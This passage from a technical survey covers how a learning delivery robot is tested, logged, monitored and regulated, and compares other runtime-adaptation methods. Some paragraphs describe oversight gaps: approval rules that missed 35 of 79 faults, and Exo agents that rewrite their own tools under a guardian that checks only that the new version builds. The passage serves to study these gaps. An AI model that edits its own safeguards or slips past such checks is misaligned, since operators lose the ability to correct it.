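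Engineers can avoid most of this by testing each policy separately. If the robot makes about 370 trips on each route without a failure, they can be 95% confident that both failure rates are below 1%. Any mixture of the two routes then also has a failure rate below 1%, so changes in the weights do not matter. Engineers still have to restart the count if a policy, a sensor or the building changes.

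Another option is to treat a whole period of learning as a single test. In a simulator, each run could start from the approved weights, generate random obstacles and let the robot learn for a month. If the calculated risk stays within its limit in all 300 such months, the chance that it will exceed the limit in a new month is below about 1%, again with 95% confidence. The weights may change during a run, because the test covers those changes. A new update rule or reward would require new runs. The simulated obstacles also have to resemble the real ones, so conditions typed in by hand, as in Lero's crosswalk test, cannot support such a bound.

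### Risks too small to test

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) explains that critical control systems typically need fewer than one failure per billion uses. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take three billion uses without a failure. Showing fewer than one failure per million trips would still take three million trips without a failure, or about eight years for a fleet of 50 robots that each make 20 trips a day.

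Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers must therefore add a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning at present. They propose trusting the learned part as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards that engineers can verify. The argument applies only weakly to the delivery robot's weights, since anyone can read a table of two numbers, but much more strongly to an image recogniser that detects whether somebody is in the corridor. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the guards often depend on such recognisers too.

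### What to log

An operating log has to show which version of the robot was running at any moment and why it acted as it did.

| When | What to record |
|---|---|
| Before each trip | the situation and the belief in it, the weights and counts, the probability of each policy, the calculated risk |
| After each trip | the policy proposed and the one carried out, the outcome and reward, close passes, stops and shield corrections, the new weights |
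| At each change | versions of the software, update rule, reward, safe menu and sensors, who made the change and why |

In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) proposes strict rules for such records, intended for AI agents in high-risk work. Each approval applies only to the versions the reviewer saw, and lapses if any of them changes before the agent acts. A learned component can never approve an important action or widen its own limits. A missing record counts as an operational fault that must be dealt with at once.

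The delivery robot's approval should cover its update rule and a range of weights. If it covered only one set of weights, the robot would lose its approval after every trip, because it updates its weights each time. With a range, the approval lapses only when the weights leave the range or someone changes the rule.

### Three drift alarms

The best single alarm uses the calculated risk, because it responds to changes in both the weights and the blockage rate. With a requirement of 3 collisions per 1,000 trips, the robot could send a warning at 2.7 and stop learning at 3. Restoring the approved weights is the right response only if the weights caused the rise. If obstacles now block route one on 15% of trips, even the approved weights give about 3.2 collisions per 1,000. In that case, the robot should stop using route two and call a person whenever it meets an obstacle.

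A second alarm compares the robot's actual choices with the approved weights. At a weight of 0.1, the robot should choose route two at A on about 10 of 100 trips, and has a 1% chance of choosing it on 18 or more. An alarm set at 18 catches faults that don't appear in the weights, such as a bug in the program that makes the choice. If the true share has risen to 20%, the alarm goes off in about 73% of 100-trip periods, and a smaller change may take several hundred trips to detect.

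The third alarm should use a warning sign that is more common than collisions. Suppose the robot normally passes too close to someone on 2% of trips, and engineers want to know if this rises to 6%. They can keep a running score that starts at 0 and never falls below it. Each trip with a close pass adds ln(0.06/0.02), or 1.10, and each trip without one subtracts 0.04. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. If the alarm goes off when the score reaches 4, it detects the rise after somewhat more than 100 trips on average and gives a false alarm once in a few thousand trips.

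Anyone nearby should be able to stop the robot, but far fewer people should be able to restart it. A named safety engineer could restore the approved weights after finding the cause. Only the person or body that approved the robot should accept a new range of weights or a higher alarm threshold, and a manager responsible for delivery times should not do so alone. No reset should erase the log. If nobody answers an alarm by its deadline, the robot should use its fallback, in line with Zabolotnii's rule that a missed review never counts as approval.

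Alarms detect only what somebody has decided to measure. Zabolotnii tested the proposed rules on constructed cases in which a coding agent tried to change files. Another company's AI model wrote one set of these cases without seeing the rules. In that set, the rules let through 35 of the 79 faults they should have caught, because no check measured those faults.

### Europe's Machinery Regulation

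From 20 January 2027, a delivery robot sold in the European Union will come under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 and does not cover road vehicles or aircraft, which have their own laws.

The regulation singles out safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A safety function reduces a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* gives anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people as examples of AI that affects safety. According to Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation*, manufacturers of the listed self-evolving systems cannot certify the product themselves and need an independent assessment body.

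Under this definition, a table used only to choose faster routes is probably not a safety function if a separate shield prevents collisions. The weight for stopping at the blind corner is harder to classify, because stopping there is a precaution. The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so it is not entirely clear whether the term covers systems that learn in the factory and then stay frozen.

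The Machinery Regulation also contains rules that bear directly on weight drift:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that are foreseeable, at the time of sale, from the machine's intended evolution.
- The control system must prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning.
- A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
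- Software-based safety systems in such machines must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year. The log of safety software versions must remain available for five.

The second rule appears to forbid unrestricted drift like that at the blind corner. It does not rule out learning within a range that the manufacturer has shown to be safe.

A machine that changes after sale may count as "substantially modified", but only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change. The change must also create a hazard or increase a risk, and require new guards, protective devices or measures for stability or strength. Planned learning therefore falls outside the definition, as does unplanned drift that engineers can correct by restoring the weights without adding protection.

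### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has more specific rules for high-risk systems that keep learning. *Article 15* requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The hot stove effect, in which a robot abandons a good route after early bad luck, is arguably such a loop.

A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a change that may affect its compliance. However, the European Commission's *Recital 128* page states that changes to the algorithm and its performance through learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. A provider could rely on this by submitting the update rule, the permitted range of weights and the evidence for that range. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under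 the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification as of June 2026.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates and scope of these rules. It came into force on 27 July 2026.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
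| AI Act rules for listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | by 2 August 2028 |

The last row is included because the omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime for products, so the rule on feedback loops will not apply directly to the delivery robot. Instead, the European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary that reprints the amendments, these must reflect the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

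The exception for predetermined learning is not on that list. A robot maker would have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's definition of substantial modification, which excludes changes the manufacturer planned.

### Medical devices, aviation and functional safety

American law has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Since December 2022, it has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) together with the device. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one.

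In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI-enabled devices for a plan in three parts. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The plan can include updates the software makes automatically and updates that differ between sites. For a system like the delivery robot, the first part would give the permitted range of weights, the second the tests and alarms, and the third the calculated risk across that range.

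European aviation is more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) March 2024 guidance covers only models that finish learning before approval and then stay frozen, so it offers no route to approval for a system that learns in flight. The omnibus did not change this. It requires the Commission to consider the AI Act's high-risk requirements when writing several kinds of aviation rules, but leaves approval with the existing aviation authorities (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

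IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, is older and was not designed for learned weights. It grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, the most demanding. For levels 2 to 4, the 2010 edition marks two related techniques as "not recommended": using artificial intelligence to correct faults, and dynamic reconfiguration, in which software reorganises itself around failed hardware. Developers may still use them but have to justify the choice.

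The numerical targets in IEC 61508 also make learning inside a safety function hard to justify by testing. At level 2, a continuously operating function may have at most one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three million hours without such a failure, or more than 300 years for a single robot. Engineers who follow the standard therefore have a strong reason to keep learned weights out of the safety function and use a fixed shield or a trusted controller instead.

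## Other ways to adapt at runtime and when to prefer them

Learned weights suit a system that faces the same choice many times, has a few prepared policies and can tolerate some failures while it learns. The delivery robot is such a system, as long as a failure only makes a load late. Learned weights don't suit a website that must start a server before a surge of traffic, because they would change only after the surge had slowed the site down. They also don't suit a walking robot with a broken leg, because its prepared policies may all fail.

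### Fixed rules and strategies ranked by utility

The simplest alternative is a rule that engineers write in advance, such as lowering the website's dimmer to 70% when pages become slow. It needs no trials and is easy to read. But several rules may apply at once, and they provide no way to work out which response is worth most.

Rainbow, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced in 2004, calculates which strategy to use. Engineers write several strategies as short trees of steps, with a check after each step. They also estimate how likely each branch is and how it would affect qualities such as speed and cost. Rainbow scores each effect between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the importance of that quality, and picks the strategy with the highest expected total.

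Suppose that, for a slow website, speed has a weight of 0.5, full content 0.3 and low cost 0.2. If adding a server helps, it scores 0.9 for speed, 1 for content and 0.5 for cost, a total of 0.85. If it doesn't help, the speed score is 0.3 and the total is 0.55. With an 80% chance of success, the expected score is 0.79. Simplifying the pages scores 0.77 if it works and 0.47 if it doesn't, so with a 95% chance of success its expected score is 0.755. Rainbow therefore adds the server, but it would simplify the pages if the server's chance of success were below about 68%.

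That chance is a success estimate, which a system could update from its own records. Rainbow keeps it separate from the importance of each quality, whereas a KnowLang weight can mix the two. If the owners of a Rainbow system decide that cost matters more, they can change its importance without changing the success estimate. According to *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025), most methods for choosing adaptations at runtime rank them by estimated benefit.

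Fixed rules perform badly when adaptations take time to work. Pandey and colleagues tested two sets of rules on SWIM, a simulated website that replays recorded traffic and can use up to three servers. A new server takes 60 seconds to start. Under the two sets of rules, 29% and 35% of the website's responses were late.

Rules are the best choice when engineers can list the conditions that matter and know a good response to each. They also suit precautions that should not depend on recent results, such as stopping at a blind corner.

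### Planning ahead with a probabilistic model

Moreno, Cámara and colleagues, in *Proactive Self-Adaptation under Uncertainty*, argue that self-adaptive systems tend to respond to each change without accounting for upcoming needs. Their method models the system and its surroundings over a short period ahead and assigns probabilities to different levels of traffic. A model checker finds the plan with the highest expected utility. The system carries out the first step, takes new measurements and plans again.

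The method is "latency-aware", which means that the model includes the time each adaptation takes. Suppose a server takes two minutes to start and subtracts 1 point a minute, and there is a 30% chance of a surge in two minutes. Starting the server now subtracts 2 extra points whether or not the surge comes. If the system waits and the surge comes, the site loses 10 points a minute until the server is ready, or 20 points in all. Waiting therefore loses 0.3 × 20 = 6 points on average, so the system should start the server now. It should do so whenever the chance of a surge is above 10%.

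The model also includes servers that are still starting, so the planner doesn't start a second one for the same surge. A rule based only on the current response time can make this mistake.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. A site with five possible actions at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) possible plans. *PRESTO* (2022) adds that the planner of Moreno and colleagues must update its whole model when conditions change. PRESTO instead derives a formula once and then puts new probabilities into it, as engineers could do with the delivery robot's collision formula.

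Moreno, Strichman and two colleagues proposed a faster search in 2017, using the cross-entropy method. In each round, the planner draws a few hundred random plans, scores them and keeps the best tenth. If it draws 200 plans and 15 of the best 20 begin by starting a server, that first step gets a probability of 0.75 in the next round. After 20 such rounds, the planner has scored only 4,000 plans, and most new ones resemble the best it has found. It may miss the optimal plan, but in tests on two very different systems it came close within a fraction of a second, up to 40 times faster than the previous fastest method. The probabilities resemble selection weights, except that the planner learns them from simulated outcomes and discards them after each decision.

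Other researchers reduce the number of options before analysing them in detail. *Reducing Run-Time Adaptation Space via Analysis of Possible Utility Bounds* (Stevens and Bagheri) does this by calculating limits on how useful an adaptation could be. *Deep Learning for Effective and Efficient Reduction of Large Adaptation Spaces* (Weyns, Gheibi and colleagues, 2022) trains a neural network to predict which options will meet the goals, and analyses only those. In tests on simulated sensor networks with 216 and 4,096 possible configurations, the results were almost as good as those from analysing every option. The smaller network also exists physically on a university campus, but extensive experiments on it would have taken too long.

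Planning works better when adaptations are slow and engineers can forecast conditions well. It doesn't require failed trials, but inaccurate probabilities can lead to poor plans. If the true chance of a surge were 5%, a planner using an estimate of 30% would lose 1 point on average each time it started a server.

### Steering towards a target with control theory

A thermostat-like controller repeatedly measures the gap between a result and its target, then adjusts a setting to reduce that gap. The website's controller might adjust the dimmer to keep the response time at 750 milliseconds. *A Hybrid Approach Combining Control Theory and AI for Engineering Self-Adaptive Systems* (2020) requires such a design to provide numerical guarantees that the system will reach its target in time, even with errors and noise.

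A small example shows where such a guarantee comes from. Suppose that raising the dimmer from 0 to 1 adds g milliseconds to the response time, and the controller uses the rule

new dimmer = old dimmer − k × (response time − 750)

Each adjustment multiplies the remaining error by 1 − gk. If g is 1,000 and k is 0.0005, the error halves each time, so a response time of 900 milliseconds falls to 825 and then to about 788. The error shrinks as long as gk is between 0 and 2, so the site reaches its target for any g below 4,000. If heavy traffic raises g to 5,000, each correction overshoots and makes the error 1.5 times as large, so the dimmer swings back and forth until it hits its limits.

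Engineers can therefore prove that the controller works without knowing g exactly, as long as g stays within a known range. A comparable proof for learned weights requires assumptions about how often each policy succeeds. But this kind of controller needs a setting that it can adjust by degrees. It could regulate the delivery robot's speed, but it couldn't choose between route one and route two because there are no intermediate settings between them.

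Model predictive control adds planning. At each step, the controller finds the sequence of settings u that minimises

J = Σ [Q(y − r)² + Pu²]

where y is the predicted result, r the target, and Q and P set the importance of accuracy and of small settings. The sum covers a fixed number of future steps, and engineers can add limits on u and y. As in latency-aware planning, the controller carries out only the first step before it calculates again.

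Chen and colleagues add a second layer that changes the controller's objectives. In their example, a smart room normally balances comfort against energy costs but gives comfort more importance in extreme weather. This makes the controller more flexible, but a test under one set of priorities may not show how it behaves under another. Engineers who approve such a system need to check the range of priorities, as they would check a range of selection weights.

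Pandey and colleagues list SWIM results for both PLA, the latency-aware planner, and CobRA, a model predictive controller. The total score combines speed, optional content and the cost of servers.

| Method | Responses with optional content | Late responses | Average number of servers | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, first set | 91% | 28.8% | 2.5 | 2,647 |
| Fixed rules, second set | 88% | 35.1% | 2.4 | 1,740 |
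| PLA | 69% | 0.6% | 2.8 | 5,306 |
| CobRA | 89% | 3.3% | 3.0 | 5,378 |

PLA and CobRA both scored about twice as much as the better set of rules. Their totals differ by only 1.4%, but CobRA kept all three servers running and showed more optional content, while PLA had far fewer late responses. An owner who loses customers over late pages should prefer PLA regardless of the totals.

### Online reinforcement learning with many options

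Planning and control need a model of how actions affect results. Online reinforcement learning methods such as Q-learning instead learn from trials on the running system. They suit systems where designers cannot predict the effects of an adaptation but can measure them, and where the system's choices affect later conditions.

Those trials can be very slow when there are many options. A service with ten optional features that work in any combination has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. Random exploration does not distinguish among them, even though many share the same fault. *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Quinton and colleagues, 2019) describes a web application with more than 1,000 users at once. Only one combination, minimal data logging with the search function on, keeps its response time below 500 milliseconds. In this example, random exploration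 finds that combination on the sixth attempt.

Metzger and colleagues guide the learner's exploration with a feature model, a tree that groups related features and defines which combinations are allowed. For example, search and recommendations are two branches of "content discovery", and recommendations need at least a medium level of logging. The learner explores combinations that include one feature before moving to a closely related feature. When developers release a new version, the learner compares the old and new trees, drops combinations that no longer exist and tries the added ones first.

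In experiments on four real-world systems, using the tree's structure, which shows which features are related, made learning 7.2% faster on average, while using the differences between versions made it 64.6% faster. For a cloud management system, Metzger and colleagues also report 12% lower energy use and 74% fewer migrations of virtual machines. In the group's later experiments with a cloud manager, the benefits were much smaller, with energy savings of about 0.2% at most.

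A designer can apply the same idea to a table of weights. If engineers open a third route for the delivery robot, the robot should try it soon instead of waiting to pick it at random, as long as the route is on the safe menu.

### Practising before acting

Some methods move most of the trials into a simulator. *A Meta Reinforcement Learning-based Approach for Self-Adaptive System* (Zhang, Tei and colleagues, 2021) does this for a mobile robot whose path may be blocked. Its method, MeRAP, builds models by combining separate descriptions of the building, the robot's abilities and its goals. In the paper's example, three sets of blocked locations, two motor speeds and three destinations give 18 models. MeRAP trains a neural network on all of them so that a few further updates will adapt it to whichever combination the robot encounters.

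In most tests, MeRAP adapted within ten updates. Its fastest version found a new plan in 0.63% of the time an ordinary online learner took, but required the most training beforehand. When the robot was given a fourth destination not included in its training, its earlier experience could lead it to settle on a poor route. A table of weights has a similar weakness if the system using it mistakes a new situation for a familiar one, but an engineer can find the mistake more easily in a table than in a neural network.

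After conditions change, *TwinLoop* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains the system's learners in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the running system. The twin starts from the system's current state and runs the training about 25 times faster than real time. *TwinLoop* then transfers the learners' improved decision rules to the running system.

In the test, vehicles could process computing tasks themselves or send them to one of 16 roadside servers. When 20 more vehicles joined and the tasks became heavier, the average task took 27.0 seconds with decision rules frozen after earlier training, 18.3 seconds with online learning alone, and 10.2 seconds with one round of practice in the twin. After half the servers slowed down, practice reduced the average less, from 11.9 seconds to 10.5, but it reduced the time exceeded by the slowest 1% of tasks from 66.9 seconds to 29.9. Once conditions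 became easy again, online learning alone was slightly faster.

These results are probably optimistic because the "physical" system was a simulation built with the same software as the twin, whereas a twin of a real system would get some details wrong. The test also assumed that the twin could obtain a consistent snapshot of every vehicle and server, which is difficult when they are spread across a city.

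### Several learners that affect one another

When two systems share an environment, the best choice for one can depend on what the other does. Suppose two delivery robots each earn 10 points by taking route one and 7 by taking route two, but lose 8 points between them if they meet in route one's corridor. If each robot chooses without considering the other, both take route one and earn 10 + 10 − 8 = 12 points in total. If one takes route two instead, they earn 17.

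Dragan, Metzger and Pohl (2023), in *Towards the decentralized coordination of multiple self-adaptive systems*, explain that a central supervisor could resolve such conflicts, but not if the systems have different owners. In 2025, according to Researchr's *Paul-Andrei Dragan* page, Dragan and colleagues presented a version for online reinforcement learning that uses factored Q-learning and constraint optimisation. Factored Q-learning splits the value of a joint choice into smaller parts. For the two robots, these are

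Q(a₁, a₂) = Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂) + Q₁₂(a₁, a₂)

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the robots' own values and Q₁₂ is the effect of their choices on each other. Constraint optimisation then searches for the combination with the highest total.

The reduction grows with the number of robots. Five robots with four routes each have 4⁵ = 1,024 joint choices. If the robots affect each other only in pairs, the method needs 20 values for individual robots and 160 for pairs. It would miss a jam that occurs only when three robots meet, unless the designer added a term for groups of three.

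A fleet with a shared weight table has no equivalent of Q₁₂. If route one looks best, every robot takes it, and the resulting jam lowers that route's weight for all of them at once. They may all switch to route two and jam that too. Coordinated learning is worth its extra complexity when such effects are common, but simply limiting the number of robots in a corridor may be enough.

### Relearning how to move with a world model

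A robot can use a weight table to choose another route, but not to learn to walk with a damaged leg. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) describes robots that keep learning how to move. Each robot has a world model, a neural network that predicts the robot's sensor readings and rewards over the next 15 steps. If the errors in either prediction move more than three standard deviations from their usual level, the robot starts to retrain. It uses new experience to correct the world model, then improves its movements mainly by practicing in situations simulated by the model. Training ends when the rewards, prediction errors and learning signals have all stabilized.

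In the first tests, which were in simulation, Domberg and Schildbach cut the top speed of three motors in a four-legged robot's right hind leg to a third of normal, which made the robot trip and sometimes fall. In nine runs, its walk became stable after about four minutes on average. In another run, the learning never settled and the system eventually stopped it.

They then moved a controller from a simulator to a real one-tenth-scale car. At first, the car drove jerkily and crashed. It became stable after about eight minutes, and after more than half an hour it earned nearly as much reward as in the simulator. When the researchers put socks on its rear wheels to reduce their grip, the car spun on some corners, its reward fell by about 20%, and it learned to drive slightly slower.

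The socks also exposed a weakness in the detector. The model's error in predicting how fast the car was turning rose sharply, but averaging it with the other errors almost hid the change. A designer should therefore monitor important measurements separately.

The method needs no list of possible faults, so it is attractive for a machine that nobody can repair, such as a rover on another planet. But the robot has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. It also discards old experience when it retrains, so it may have to relearn how to drive without socks. Domberg and Schildbach did not compare the method with any other form of adaptation. Engineers also have no simple way to check what a neural network with 12 million parameters has learned.

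### Searching a store of behaviours after damage

Cully, Clune, Tarapore and Mouret proposed a much faster way to recover from damage in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015). Before using the robot, they spent a great deal of computing time building a repertoire of ways to move. For their six-legged robot, they sorted gaits by how much time each leg spent on the ground, with five levels per leg, and stored the fastest gait found for each of the 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. After about 40 million simulated trials, the repertoire held roughly 13,000 gaits.

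A damaged robot tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures its real speed. If the gait is slower than predicted, the robot also lowers its predictions for similar gaits. Suppose it predicts 0.30 metres per second for one gait, 0.29 for a very similar one and 0.25 for one that barely uses the left front leg. If that leg is broken, the first gait might reach only 0.10. The robot then lowers its prediction for the similar gait to, say, 0.13 and tries the third. It stops searching when a gait it has tried reaches at least 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for the others.

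The real robot recovered from five kinds of damage, including a missing leg, in less than two minutes each time, without needing to diagnose the fault. The method also worked for 14 different joint faults on a robotic arm.

The legged robot had to be reset before each trial, which would not be possible in a collapsed building. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret removed this requirement in 2018 with a version that chooses a new movement after each step while the robot continues towards its destination. In 2020, Kaushik, Desreumaux and Mouret prepared several repertoires for different conditions, such as a slippery floor or a blocked joint, and had the robot identify which one fitted best.

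A repertoire is in effect a very large set of policies, but one result changes the estimates for thousands of them. This makes it the best choice when engineers have a good simulator and many different behaviours could achieve the same goal. It is less useful for the delivery robot's two routes, which have so little in common that a failure on one is weak evidence about the other. Trying gaits is acceptable only where a fall would do little harm.

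### Language-model agents that plan and rewrite their own tools

Language models can propose a response without a list of policies or a mathematical model. POLARIS, a system by Pandey and colleagues, uses simple rules for emergencies and a language model for longer-term planning. A separate program rejects plans that break fixed limits, such as using more than three servers. A second language model revises the planner's instructions and thresholds based on past decisions. For example, it might lower the server utilization that triggers a response from 90% to 80%.

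Pandey and colleagues tested POLARIS on SWIM with four language models that are now outdated. The version with GPT-5 had the highest score, 5,445, only 1.3% above CobRA and 2.6% above PLA. The two versions with Gemini models scored below both CobRA and PLA. Between 4.9% and 6.2% of POLARIS's responses were late, compared with 3.3% for CobRA and 0.6% for PLA, although Pandey and colleagues conclude that POLARIS combines higher scores with fewer late responses.

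A more serious problem with the comparison is that its scores probably come from different set-ups, so they do not show which method is best. Pandey and colleagues took the scores for PLA and CobRA from an earlier study and ran most of the other methods themselves, including PLA-SDP, a faster version of PLA that should make the same decisions. PLA-SDP scored 4,089, which is 1,217 points below PLA's published score. That gap is almost nine times as large as POLARIS's lead over PLA.

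The tests of POLARIS's parts are more convincing. With one of the Gemini models, removing the language model that revises the instructions cut the score from 5,294 to 3,904 and tripled the share of late responses to 18%. A decision took about 7.6 seconds, which is acceptable for a website whose servers need a minute to start but too slow for a robot that has to avoid hitting someone.

*Exo* goes further by letting agents rewrite their own harness, including their tools, memory and method of improvement, but not the record of what they have done. A separate "guardian" decides whether to activate each new version. By default, it checks only that the version builds, so it would accept one that works but omits a precaution.

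So far, letting agents edit themselves has mainly reduced costs. On AppWorld, a set of tasks that use everyday apps, agents learned from 50 tasks and then attempted 100 related ones. Agents that could edit themselves and agents that couldn't both completed 96.9% of the new tasks, but the self-editing agents cost $0.14 per task instead of $0.36. In a long computer game, the self-editing agents cost more than rival systems at first because they were building tools, but they recovered the expense within 25 to 86 minutes.

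The investment was wasted when the work did not repeat. On quests that each required different steps, Exo cost $0.28 per point, compared with $0.21 and $0.24 for the two alternatives. A weaker language model gained almost nothing because it made few edits and did not reuse its new tools.

Language-model agents are worth considering when situations vary too much for prepared policies, mistakes are reversible, and a separate program can check every action. They are a poor choice for deciding between two known routes, because a small table is cheaper, faster and easier to approve. Agents that learn from experience have also become less safe after learning from harmless tasks, so engineers should test each revision for safety as well as cost.

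### Choosing between the methods

None of these experiments includes KnowLang or a similar table of weights. The closest evidence comes from bandit systems such as REX, whose developers compared it mainly with trying every option once. The results for websites, sensor networks and roadside servers come from simulators, and only the tests of continual learning and repertoire search used physical robots. The scores also measure different things. SWIM's score has no term for injuries, and Exo's savings in dollars cannot be compared with a robot's recovery time.

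A fair comparison would test every method in the same simulated building, with the same obstacles and people, and count collisions both during and after learning. It would also measure the effort needed to build each method's model or simulator. Without such a test, engineers have to choose mainly by what they know in advance and which failures they can accept.

Engineers can also use different methods for different decisions. The delivery robot could use a controller for its speed, a fixed rule for the blind corner, a planner for its battery, and learned weights only for choosing between acceptable routes. If the robot behaves badly, engineers can examine each part separately.

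| Method | What engineers must know beforehand | Trials on the running system | What they can guarantee | How readable a decision is | What happens in an unforeseen situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy weights | The situations and a safe set of policies | A few to hundreds | A limit on risk, if every allowed policy meets it | Easy to read, but explaining a weight requires a log | The system uses a policy for the wrong situation, or its fallback |
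| Fixed rules and utility ranking | The conditions, responses and their effects | None | Compliance with rules that engineers can check in advance | Very easy | No rule applies, or an unsuitable one does |
| Planning ahead | Probabilities for the system and its surroundings | None, apart from data for the model | The best plan under the model, if the search is complete | Engineers can repeat the calculation | The planner relies on a wrong model until someone corrects it |
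| Control theory | A target and the approximate effect of each setting | A few, to measure that effect | Reaching the target within a stated range of conditions | Easy for a simple controller, harder with predictions | Small changes are harmless, but large ones can cause swings |
| Online reinforcement learning | The possible actions and a good reward | Often hundreds or thousands | Little without a shield | Easy for a small table, poor for a neural network | The system learns by trial and error, including harmful errors |
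| Continual learning with a world model | A reward and usually a simulator | Minutes to more than half an hour in the tests | No assurance that it will recover | Poor | The robot may detect the change and relearn |
| Repertoire search | A simulator of the undamaged robot | Usually a few | No assurance that a stored behaviour will work | Engineers can see which behaviours it tried and how they did | The robot recovers if a stored behaviour still works |
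| Language-model agents | Goals, tools and firm limits | Few to begin with, more to improve | Only what separate checks enforce | Explanations are readable but may not give the real cause | The agent can propose a new response, which may be wrong |
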